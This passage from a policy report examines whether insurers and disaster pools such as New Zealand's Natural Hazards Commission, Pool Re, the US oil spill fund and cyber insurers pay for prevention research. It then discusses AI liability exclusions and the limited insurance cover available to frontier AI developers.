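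The Commission spends about NZ$10 million a year, or 1.1% of the NZ$908 million it collected in levies in 2024–25, on around 85 projects. Many grants are small. In the 2026 round, 13 projects received up to NZ$100,000 each over two years (Commission, *$1.2 million boost for new natural hazards resilience*). A wider "resilience" budget, which also covers hazard monitoring, computer models of losses and public education, is NZ$33.3 million for 2026–27 (Commission, *Statement of Performance Expectations 2026/27*, 2026).

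EQC's largest research commitment has been GeoNet, a national network of instruments that monitors earthquakes, volcanoes, landslides and tsunamis. Anyone can use the data for free. EQC (2005) announced an extra NZ$3 million a year for the network, on top of the NZ$5 million a year it had paid since 2001. EQC (2021) reported that by 2021 it was paying close to NZ$14 million a year and had spent nearly NZ$190 million in total.

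### From earthquake records to building rules

Scientists use GeoNet's data in the National Seismic Hazard Model, which estimates how likely strong shaking is at any place in the country. Officials use the model when they set the Building Code, and engineers use it to design dams and bridges. A levy on building work paid for half of the most recent revision, and EQC's insurance levy paid for the other half, according to a 2021 Cabinet paper released in *Bridging Funding for GeoNet and the National Seismic Hazard Model* (DPMC, 2023).

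The scientists finished the revision in 2022, and their estimates of the hazard rose sharply. The Commission then put the new hazard model into its loss model, which estimates how much an earthquake would cost it.

Research like this can make reinsurance more expensive for an insurer, because reinsurers may charge more if they learn that the danger is greater than they thought. But reinsurers also charge for uncertainty, which research can reduce. *Sustainable arrangements for GeoNet and the National Seismic Hazard Model* (2023), a briefing from the business ministry, MBIE, argues that good information gives reinsurers the confidence to keep covering New Zealand. The Commission spent NZ$446 million on reinsurance in 2024–25, so a price cut of just over 2% would pay for all its research projects. Because its losses are correlated, the Commission has to buy reinsurance every year, which gives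 it a reason to fund research even in years without a disaster.

### What the Canterbury earthquakes changed

Earthquakes in the Canterbury region in 2010 and 2011 devastated Christchurch and cost the Commission about NZ$12.6 billion. It paid about NZ$6.0 billion of this from its reserves and NZ$5.0 billion from reinsurance, and covered the rest with investment returns and new levies. After another large earthquake in 2016, it needed NZ$0.2 billion from the government, which guarantees its claims. It still has only about NZ$0.5 billion in reserves, and it estimates that a major earthquake on the Wellington Fault would cost it NZ$15 billion.

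The disaster used up the reserves but did not end the research. EQC paid GeoNet more in 2021 than in 2005. A private insurer that had lost its reserves might have closed its laboratory or gone bankrupt. EQC could carry on because insured homeowners still paid the levy and the government guaranteed its claims.

The earthquakes also raised new research questions. New Zealand's Building Code is mainly meant to save lives, and engineers often meet it by designing buildings to bend and crack as they absorb shaking. Many modern buildings in Christchurch protected the people inside but were too badly damaged to be worth repairing. A house that has to be demolished can cost an insurer as much as one that collapses, so EQC had a financial reason to look beyond the code's requirements.

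EQC supported a study of wooden houses on slopes, for example, after data from Christchurch showed that the same shaking damaged them more than houses on flat ground. Researchers built four foundations on a sloping field, two to the current standard and two in the style used before the 1970s, and simulated an earthquake. Adding sheets of plywood more than doubled the performance of the older type. EQC also funded the doctoral studies of Ashkan Hashemi, an engineer who worked on a joint that slides to absorb shaking and then pulls the building back into line. Builders had used the joint in 12 buildings by 2021.

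EQC spent nearly NZ$190 million on GeoNet over twenty years, or 1.5% of the cost of the Canterbury earthquakes. At that price, the research could plausibly have paid for itself, but nobody has shown that it did. Monitoring doesn't strengthen houses, and most New Zealanders live in houses built long before the latest research.

### Who should pay for GeoNet?

The insurer's support for GeoNet later fell steeply, and the government took over most of the cost. In 2023–24 the insurer contributed 10.8% of the network's NZ$37.0 million, or about NZ$4 million (GeoNet, 2025). Part of the background, according to the 2021 Cabinet paper, is that emergency managers, power companies and many others had come to depend on GeoNet, and its costs had outgrown what its funders could pay, especially from insurance levies.

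This was a reasonable response to a spillover, because homeowners had been paying for a service the whole country used. It also exposed GeoNet to government budget cuts. GeoNet expects its state funding to decline significantly, and ministers want users to make up the difference. The law requires the Commission to support research in general, but it doesn't protect any particular programme.

### How insurers abandoned terrorism cover

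Before 11 September 2001, most American commercial policies neither named nor excluded terrorism, so insurers were providing silent cover at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers bore much of the loss, and many stopped covering terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal in January 2002. Insurers then had to keep the whole risk or drop it. Most states let them exclude terrorism from commercial property policies, but state law required workers' compensation insurance to cover injuries from it.

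Congress restored terrorism cover with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer it to commercial customers. Under the current terms, after a sufficiently large attack each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest, until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance, but the government can recover money later through a surcharge on policies. No fund builds up between attacks, and the Act sets aside no money for research into preventing them.

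### Pool Re: plenty of capital, few claims

Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier, when IRA bombs made it impossible to insure commercial buildings in major cities against terrorism. In 1993 insurers and the government created Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism cover and now has more than 100 member insurers. After 2001 it widened its cover, which had been limited to fire and explosion.

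Pool Re (2026) reports that it has paid £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993. It has arranged £13.1 billion to pay claims before it would need to draw on an unlimited government loan. It has paid the Treasury £2.37 billion so far in annual fees for access to this loan, which it has never used.

Pool Re does more about prevention than the American scheme. A specialist division studies how terrorist threats are changing and advises members and their customers on protection. Pool Re also works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for counter-terrorism, and invests alongside a government venture capital fund in early-stage security projects. Some of these projects could protect people far beyond Pool Re's membership, so they come close to upstream research. But an investor hopes to get its money back, which basic research rarely offers.

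In April 2026, Pool Re introduced a discount for insurers that include terrorism cover as standard in small businesses' policies, because about 95% of these businesses have no such cover. The discount gives a shop nothing extra for fitting stronger windows.

Pool Re could afford a large research programme. It paid its members £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025, almost as much as it has paid in claims since it began. But those claims have averaged less than £20 million a year, and at that rate, research that cut claims by a tenth would save less than £2 million a year. The financial case for research depends on a catastrophe that has not happened and whose probability nobody can reliably estimate.

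Terrorists can also adapt. Guarding one building may lead an attacker to choose another, whereas strengthening a house against earthquakes doesn't increase the risk to the house next door. The government has the intelligence and police powers to stop the attacker altogether, and a law passed in 2025 will require many public venues to prepare for attacks, so there is a limit to what an insurer's research can add.

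### Nine cents a barrel

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pools money but is not an insurer. The American government uses it to start cleaning up a spill immediately and to compensate victims when the company responsible does not pay. Congress authorised its use in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Like earthquakes, spills are rare and can be very expensive, but their losses are less correlated because each spill usually comes from one ship, well or pipeline.

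A tax on oil has supplied most of the money. Refinery operators paid 9 cents a barrel on crude oil, and importers paid the same rate on petroleum products, according to *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025) by NEFI, a fuel dealers' trade body. A refinery that received a million barrels owed $90,000 whether the tanker that delivered them was run well or badly, so the tax did almost nothing to make any company more careful.

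Liability law, rather than the fund, gives oil companies an incentive to prevent spills. Under the 1990 Act, the company responsible for a spill is strictly liable for cleanup and compensation costs, usually up to a limit. The government can also recover what the fund has spent from that company. Reactor owners have less of this incentive because they share the cost of a large accident equally under the Price-Anderson Act.

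Congress also pays for research from the fund. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, has received about $15 million a year for oil spill research. It runs Ohmsett, a large outdoor wave tank in New Jersey where engineers release real oil and measure how well floating barriers and skimmers collect it. Most of the research is about cleaning up spills, so it does more to reduce the harm they cause than to prevent them.

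The research money has been steadier than the tax. The tax lapsed from 1994 to 2006, but the bureau's predecessor still received roughly $6 million a year from the fund for research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that the fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006, when the tax returned, to $9.6 billion in 2024. The IRS, the American tax authority, confirmed that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025. Research takes $15 million a year, less than 0.2% of the balance, so the fund could support it for a long time without new income. However, Congress decides the amount each year and could cut it.

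### Why some disaster pools pay for research

Correlated losses do not by themselves prevent an insurer from funding research. They would probably have prevented an ordinary company in New Zealand from doing so, because the Canterbury earthquakes would have left it with no reserves and perhaps no customers. New Zealand's actual insurer survived because it had a compulsory levy and a government guarantee, and because it had no competitors, it could keep the savings from any research that worked.

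Those advantages are not enough to make an insurer do much research. Pool Re has an unlimited guarantee and billions of pounds, but research is not its main business. The Natural Hazards Commission describes its spending on resilience as distinctive, because many public disaster insurers abroad mainly pay claims. The commission has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, many government-backed insurers have chosen to do little research.

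The law seems to matter more. New Zealand law makes research one of the insurer's functions, and Congress made it one of the purposes of the US oil fund. Neither law guarantees generous funding, as GeoNet's finances show. A similar rule could direct money from an AI disaster fund to research even if every developer paid the same rate, but liability or regulation would still have to give each developer a reason to take care.

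The value of research also depends on the hazard. Faults move over thousands of years, so a study of one stays useful for as long as the buildings around it stand. Terrorists can change their methods within months, so a legal duty to fund research would probably have achieved less at Pool Re than it has in New Zealand, even with the same budget.

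## Cyber insurance: what insurers did to reduce attacks and losses

Hackers, like terrorists, change their methods when their targets improve their defences. But cyber insurers have far more incidents to learn from than terrorism insurers do. Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer, has paid for 13 attacks since 1993, while US-based insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025 alone (Hinton 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*).

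Cyber insurance pays for a company's own losses from an attack or computer failure, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data. It also pays compensation the company owes to others, such as customers whose data leaked. American officials once hoped that insurers would discover which safeguards work and get companies to adopt them.

### The hope for a digital sprinkler

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited insurers, security experts, academics and others to a workshop on what was holding back cyber insurance. Its record of the meeting, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), describes the hope that insurers would encourage good practice by charging well-protected companies less. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist, told the meeting that a larger market might also lead insurers to identify effective security measures, since they would need to know which ones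 deserved a discount.

The department hoped that cyber insurers would identify specific safeguards for computers, as fire insurers had for buildings. Fire safeguards such as sprinklers had become conditions of cover and later of building permits. The department's former head of cyber insurance policy, Thomas Finan, told Congress four years later that cyber insurers were "not there yet" (Finan (2016), in *Statement of Thomas Michael Finan*).

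Insurers told the department that they lacked loss data, common security standards and a good way to predict how a failure in one industry would spread to others. One underwriter feared that a single event affecting hundreds of clients could put the company out of business.

Insurers and corporate security chiefs agreed that an anonymous, shared record of incidents would help. The department set up a working group, which chose 16 kinds of information to collect, including each incident's cause, its cost and which safeguards had failed. Such a record would have resembled the anaesthetists' database of closed claims. The department hosted the discussions but did not build the record itself.

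### How insurers assess a client

A company applying for cyber insurance first answers questions about its security, such as whether it encrypts its data and how quickly it installs updates. Finan reported that insurers had stopped asking hundreds of detailed questions and usually asked 20 to 25, which let them turn away only the worst-prepared applicants.

A company's honest answers can still mislead its insurer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. The company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication, and an attacker can still get in through one of those accounts.

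According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers then base the price on the company's revenue and industry rather than its security. Two retailers of the same size might therefore pay about the same, even if one tests its backups every month and the other has none. A thorough inspection would reveal the difference, but it costs money and annoys customers. They report that many insurers keep using questionnaires because they fear losing clients to less demanding rivals.

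Assessment has improved since then. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper for international financial regulators, describes a shift from questionnaires towards continuous checks. An insurer's software can scan a client's internet-facing systems from outside, much as an attacker would, and find a server with a known flaw. These scans reveal little about the inside of the network, such as whether the backups work. Cloud companies can supply some of the missing information. Google, for example, checks a customer's cloud settings against a security benchmark and can send the results directly to certain insurers.

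Insurers also increasingly require particular safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication, reliable backups and endpoint detection (software that looks for suspicious activity on laptops and servers). They may want a list of the client's important suppliers, because attackers can get in through a supplier's systems. A company with weak safeguards may pay more, get less cover or fail to get a policy.

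### Ransomware losses and the rise in premiums

Many of these requirements followed a surge in ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many attackers also steal the data and threaten to publish it. The loss ratio for American cyber insurance rose from 44.8% in 2019 to 67.8% in 2020, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021). The ratio rose at 15 of the 20 largest cyber insurers, so the increase was not limited to a few badly run companies.

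Policies that covered only cyber risks did worse. Their loss ratio, including legal defence costs, reached 73% in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch in Carrier Management (2021). The average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000 in one year.

Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients. The table's figures come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, and, for 2025, from Hinton. The last column shows premiums per policy in force for insurers based in the United States.

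| Year | All US cyber premiums | Change | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | +21% | $690 |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | +61% | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $9.69 billion | +48% | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | +2% | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | −7% | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | +3.5% | $1,280 |

The average premium rose 2.7 times in two years. The average is low because most policies are small cyber add-ons to other business insurance, and it fell in 2025 partly because the number of these add-ons rose 54%. Insurers were also cutting prices, and by early 2026 they had done so for eight quarters in a row, although the loss ratio had risen from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. AM Best warned that insurers would struggle to lower the ratio while prices kept falling (Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026)).

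Insurers also reduced what they would pay after a ransomware attack, which protected them from future losses but left clients to bear more of the cost. Paying a $200,000 ransom may cost an insurer less than covering a month of the client's lost business, but the money can finance attacks on companies that other insurers cover. A prevention method that worked for everyone would avoid this conflict.

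### Do the required safeguards work?

Currat and colleagues report that the number of cyber insurance claims has levelled off or fallen in parts of the major markets, mainly because clients have become better at withstanding attacks. Average ransom payments among American clients of the insurance broker Aon fell 77% in 2024, which NAIC attributes partly to better safeguards but also to better negotiation.

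Losses can rise even when the number of claims falls. Among Chubb's American clients with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims recently fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies a year, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected cost per policy rose by a third, from about $330,000 to $440,000. Among Chubb's small and midsize clients, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

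None of these figures isolates the effect of a particular safeguard. If an insurer turns away every company without multi-factor authentication, its claims may fall even if no company becomes safer, because the riskier ones went to a competitor or stayed uninsured. A better test would compare similar companies over the same years, some with insurers that had begun to require the safeguard and some without. Researchers would also need to know whether the companies had installed it.

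Insurers often can't tell from their own records whether better client security reduced losses. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) says data on what makes an organisation prone to cyber losses is limited. Loss ratios also vary widely from year to year. The insurer Starr's was 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025, a change far too large for better client security to explain.

The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, says the evidence suggests that cyber insurers influence their clients' security. It also cites a study in which 92% of the potential losses that clients reported fell within their cover, but this is evidence that the insurance pays out, not that it prevents attacks.

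### What research insurers paid for

Moore told the 2012 workshop that the first cyber insurer had its engineers study computer losses before it began offering cover in the late 1970s.

In June 2021, after the ransomware losses, seven insurers founded CyberAcuView to pool their data and expertise. Six of the seven were among the ten largest American cyber insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *7 Major Cyber Insurers Form Company to Coordinate Cyber Analysis, Risk Mitigation* (2021). The founders planned to analyse the causes of losses, identify the most important safeguards and teach clients about them (Agency Checklists (2021)). The Department of Homeland Security had hoped for something close to this in 2012. CyberAcuView's findings on which safeguards work would count as upstream research if it published them.

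Insurers also share data through Verisk, which sells them data and analysis. Verisk's *Strength in Numbers* says that the company's exchange contained more than 100,000 policies and over 1,000 claims. The anaesthetists' database had about four times as many claims by 1999, each reviewed by a specialist. Verisk presents its exchange mainly as a way for insurers to understand the market.

Most of the other work is loss modelling or client services. Insurers use computer models to estimate what a long cloud outage would cost them, which helps them decide how much cover to sell but doesn't make an outage less likely. They also offer staff training, security advice and help after an attack. These services can prevent losses, but mostly for the insurer's own clients.

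Insurers could do more for everyone by paying for safer software. For example, they could fund security reviews of free code that thousands of products share, or university research on programming languages that prevent common mistakes. Their spending on such work is undocumented. The cyber figures that insurers file with American regulators cover premiums, claims and legal costs but not research. Currat and colleagues list required safeguards, discounts and client services as ways insurers improve security, but don't mention funding safer software. Insurers may still give grants that such accounts leave out.

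The market is now large enough to make joint research worthwhile. Insurers based in the United States collected $7.46 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, which at a loss ratio of 53% implies claims of roughly $4 billion. If a $50 million project cut those claims by 5%, and premiums took two years to fall in response, the insurers together would save $400 million. Chubb, the largest of them with 8.4% of the premiums, would save about $34 million, so it would lose money if it funded the project alone. Even a 1% cut in claims would save the insurers $80 million together, more than the project's cost.

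Reinsurance further reduces a single insurer's incentive. The NAIC cites research that found insurers passed on 50% to 65% of the world's cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022. If Chubb passed on half of its premiums and claims, it would keep only $17 million of the saving. Reinsurers would gain the rest, so they would be natural partners in a joint project.

Insurers also pay for very little of the harm from cyber incidents. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% of worldwide economic losses. That percentage is very rough, because estimates of the losses range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. But worldwide cyber insurance premiums were only $15.3 billion in 2024, and paying all of that out in claims would have covered less than 2% of even the lowest estimate. Research that prevented $1 billion of cyber losses might therefore save insurers around $10 million,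 if they covered the average share of those losses.

The company that could fix a flaw may not pay for the damage. Participants in the 2012 workshop complained that cloud providers typically refused liability for lost data even when the providers were responsible for the loss. Cyber insurers could create demand for independently tested software by charging less to companies that use it. Fire insurers created similar demand for goods with the Underwriters Laboratories label. But cyber insurers would first have to find out which tests predict fewer claims.

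Safer software has become more valuable because attackers exploit flaws much faster than they used to. The security company CrowdStrike found that they now take about 10 hours on average to exploit a flaw, compared with 2.3 years in 2018. Few companies can install an update that quickly, so removing the flaw before the software goes on sale helps much more. Frontier AI models can now find such flaws on their own, and by April 2026 one had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Insurers could pay for similar searches of the software their clients share, and for repairs, since 99% of the flaws that model found had no fix when their existence became public.

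### How lawyers restrict forensic findings

After an attack, a company usually hires forensic specialists to find out how the intruder got in and why its safeguards failed. Its insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee them. The facts that would help prevent another attack could also help customers prove in court that the company was careless.

The lawyer therefore has a reason to keep those facts out of writing, and some lawyers prefer that nobody record which safeguards were in place. A lawyer who joins the investigation early can often treat the specialists' work as part of the company's legal defence, which makes it harder for the other side to obtain. Trout adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped the specialists from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

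This can make financial sense for the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs after a data breach, more than they spent on detecting and investigating it. But the company may repair the wrong weakness, and the insurer loses information it needs to choose safeguards for other clients. The insurer's claims file may record that an attack cost $2 million but not whether multi-factor authentication was on.

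Cyber insurers could remove clients' names from closed case files and share them with researchers, as malpractice insurers did with the anaesthetists. But researchers can learn little from a file if the lawyer kept the cause of the attack out of it.

Reporting laws can help because they take the decision about whether to disclose an incident away from the lawyer. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Participants in the 2012 workshop said coverage for such leaks was the most successful part of cyber insurance because there was so much public data on them. Other attacks mostly stayed secret. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government, but the requirement had not taken effect by October 2025.

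### War and infrastructure exclusions after NotPetya

In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world and cost roughly $10 billion. Several governments blamed the Russian military. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks, which is known as silent cover.

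Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its members in 2019 to say in every policy whether cyber risks were covered. It later issued guidance on excluding state-backed attacks. The exclusion applies to war and can also apply to state-backed attacks in peacetime, because they can spread to many companies at once.

Clearer wording helped insurers control their exposure. When British regulators tested insurers against hypothetical disasters in 2022, such as a cloud failure, silent cover accounted for about 7% of the losses, much less than in 2019. But the exclusions for state-backed attacks have made some claims harder to predict, because a company may never learn who attacked it, and hackers sometimes work for a government without being part of it. As of 2025, courts might not have ruled on the new wording.

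Many policies also exclude failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. A cyber policy typically will not pay for business lost when a storm cuts off the electricity, but it may pay if a cyberattack on the client's own systems caused the outage. Cover for failures at a supplier often applies only to suppliers named in the policy, so a company with cyber insurance can still bear the full cost of an outage at a cloud provider its policy does not name.

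These limits are understandable, because three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and each had a significant outage in 2025. But the limits also give insurers less reason to pay for research into the worst failures. For example, an insurer that excludes state-backed attacks might save nothing if a safer operating system prevented an attack like NotPetya.

### Will AI insurers repeat this record?

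Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern. They predict that insurers will again set prices mainly by a company's size and industry, because companies rarely have to report AI accidents, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers employ people who can judge whether an AI system is safe. Such pricing may keep insurers solvent, but a developer that spends heavily on safety would pay about as much as a careless one of similar size. Many businesses also depend on the same few AI models, so insurers will probably limit or exclude the largest losses, as some have already begun to do.

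Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for frequent and visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, for which insurers could build reliable models. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require tests, audits and incident reports.

Some of their evidence is more hopeful than their conclusion. They cite an IBM survey in which 97% of companies whose AI systems were breached lacked access controls for their AI. An insurer could ask about access controls without understanding how the model works. The figure would be more useful alongside the rate among companies that had no breach, because they may often have lacked the controls too.

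Trout replied in January 2026 that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome their information problem. They now scan clients continuously and agree on requiring safeguards such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. He thinks AI insurers could do something similar by attacking their clients' systems in controlled tests. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't learn to assess a new technology, but it is weaker evidence that insurers reduce harm, since a safeguard can become standard before anyone has measured how well it works.

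Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good even when an insurer can't tell how careful an AI company is. If the premium depends on how widely the company deploys its systems, doubling deployment might double the premium, which gives the company a reason to expand more slowly. He points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers can price the market as a whole even when they misjudge individual clients.

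But premiums slow a developer's expansion only if they are large compared with the profit from expanding, and if they rise with the danger. Cyber insurance prices kept falling in 2025 while claims rose by 20%, which casts doubt on the second condition. A developer racing to win a very large market might also regard even a high premium as a minor expense.

An insurer can benefit from funding research even if its pricing is crude. If researchers remove a dangerous fault from a widely used AI model, claims could fall for every client that uses it. The insurer would then save money even if it couldn't tell its safer clients from its riskier ones. It needs accurate prices mainly for loss control, where it rewards individual clients for taking precautions.

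The missing forensic reports are a more serious obstacle, because insurers and researchers need to know what caused past accidents to choose useful projects. Exclusions matter too, because insurers save nothing by preventing the largest losses if their policies don't cover them. Some findings go out of date quickly as attacks change, though Trout's example of multi-factor authentication suggests that a basic safeguard can stay useful for years. His examples of insurers paying for safety research, such as work on car headlights, come from older industries rather than cyber insurance.

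Both sides want more disclosure and welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to report on their safeguards. Trout agrees that only changes in the law can stop insurers from preferring lawyers to prevention. He would also make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, which would give their insurers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

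## General insurers and AI: exclusions and the cost of correlated losses

Most businesses that use AI rely on ordinary insurance policies, which usually cover AI losses without mentioning them. This is called silent cover. If a shop's chatbot defames someone, the shop's general liability insurer will probably have to pay. Property insurers lost heavily on silent cover in the NotPetya cyberattack, and general insurers have begun to write AI exclusions into their policies.

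General insurers know little about what they might have to pay for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on how their clients use AI.

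### The three Verisk forms

Verisk, which runs a data exchange for cyber insurers, also owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO). ISO drafts standard wording that many American insurers use in their business policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI from liability cover. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Form | What it removes | A claim the insurer could refuse |
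|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products and finished work | A balcony collapses a year after a builder used AI to design it |

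The forms define generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk based this definition on ones that government bodies and insurance regulators already used, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents. The definition covers chatbots and coding agents, but probably not a simple program that sorts parcels.

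### What "arising out of" can exclude

All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI is not the main cause. A contractor might use AI for only one estimate on a job, but if that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). *What construction companies should know*, a guide from the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that leads to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even if the contractor's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing.

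The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the managers of pension plans. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity. Because of the word "alleged", the policyholder may lose its cover if a claimant merely asserts that AI was involved. The words "any person or entity" extend the exclusion to AI used by a supplier.

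Berkley also defines AI more broadly than ISO does. Its definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it could include an email filter. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that a law firm with such an exclusion might have no cover if a client sued over case citations that an AI system had invented.

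Courts may apply these exclusions less broadly than insurers would like. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the law firm Jones Day's advice to policyholders, notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and require them to be clear. A judge might therefore refuse to apply an exclusion when AI played only an incidental part in the loss. Carrier Management reports that courts have not yet decided a leading case on the new exclusions.

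### Forms filed and forms in use

American insurers usually have to file new wording with state regulators before they can use it, so the filings are public. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions filed by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 49 states creates at least 49 records, so the number of insurers is much smaller, and CSIS puts it at more than 60.

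*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and Berkley among the insurers that had filed exclusions for commercial general liability (CGL) policies by April. The filings can't support the number in the title, because a filing in force allows an insurer to attach the exclusion to a policy but doesn't show how many policies have it. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

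Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains why an insurer might file an exclusion form and not use it. Some states respond slowly, so the insurer files early to get permission in advance, and can then apply the exclusion only to its riskiest clients.

Regulators have rarely refused insurers' requests for AI exclusions. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that they had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, put the approval rate at just over 41% for the first months of 2026, but found that regulators had refused less than 1%. Its approval rate is probably lower because regulators had not yet decided on many of the filings.

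About 40% of the exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. Insurers therefore seem most worried about very large claims.

George Lewin-Smith, whose start-up Testudo sells AI cover, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Businesses usually renew their policies once a year, so many of the exclusions insurers have filed could appear in policies during 2027.

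Counting exclusions also misses other ways insurers reduce cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, another law firm's guide, describes insurers that narrow a definition or revise the basic policy without adding a labelled AI exclusion. Others cap cover for AI losses at a small part of the policy limit. Cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover, and some cyber insurers have confirmed they will pay for fraud committed with deepfakes.

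CSIS reproduces a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. It shows no cover in 90 of the 112 combinations. The chart makes the gap look larger than it is, because a business needs only one of the eight policies to cover a given risk, and a cyber policy, for example, isn't meant to cover bodily injury. When the broker Aon did the original analysis, ordinary liability policies still covered injuries and property damage caused by AI defects, but CG 40 47 would remove that cover.

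Some insurers have moved the other way. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley now ask clients how they manage AI. The largest insurance brokers also dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer thinks it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Brokers have a commercial reason to object, since they make money by finding cover for clients, but Studer's point is fair if most office work soon involves some AI.

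### What cover could frontier developers buy?

The companies that train the most capable models have found it harder to get insurance than the businesses that use them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal, another source put the figure much lower, and everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the cover, said the insurance industry did not have enough capacity (money that insurers are willing to put at risk) for model providers.

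Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. *OpenAI, Anthropic eye investor funds to settle AI lawsuits, FT reports* (teiss) says that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus confirmed that insurance had not paid the full $1.5 billion (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It may be that no single insurer has the capacity to cover such an incident.

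OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for claims, perhaps in a captive insurer. Its job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* lists evaluating captives among the duties. A captive can organise a developer's savings and give the developer access to reinsurers, but the developer still bears every loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. A captive would therefore add little to the developer's existing reasons to pay for safety research. Harvard's captive, CRICO, was more useful because several hospitals shared it and could learn from one another's claims.

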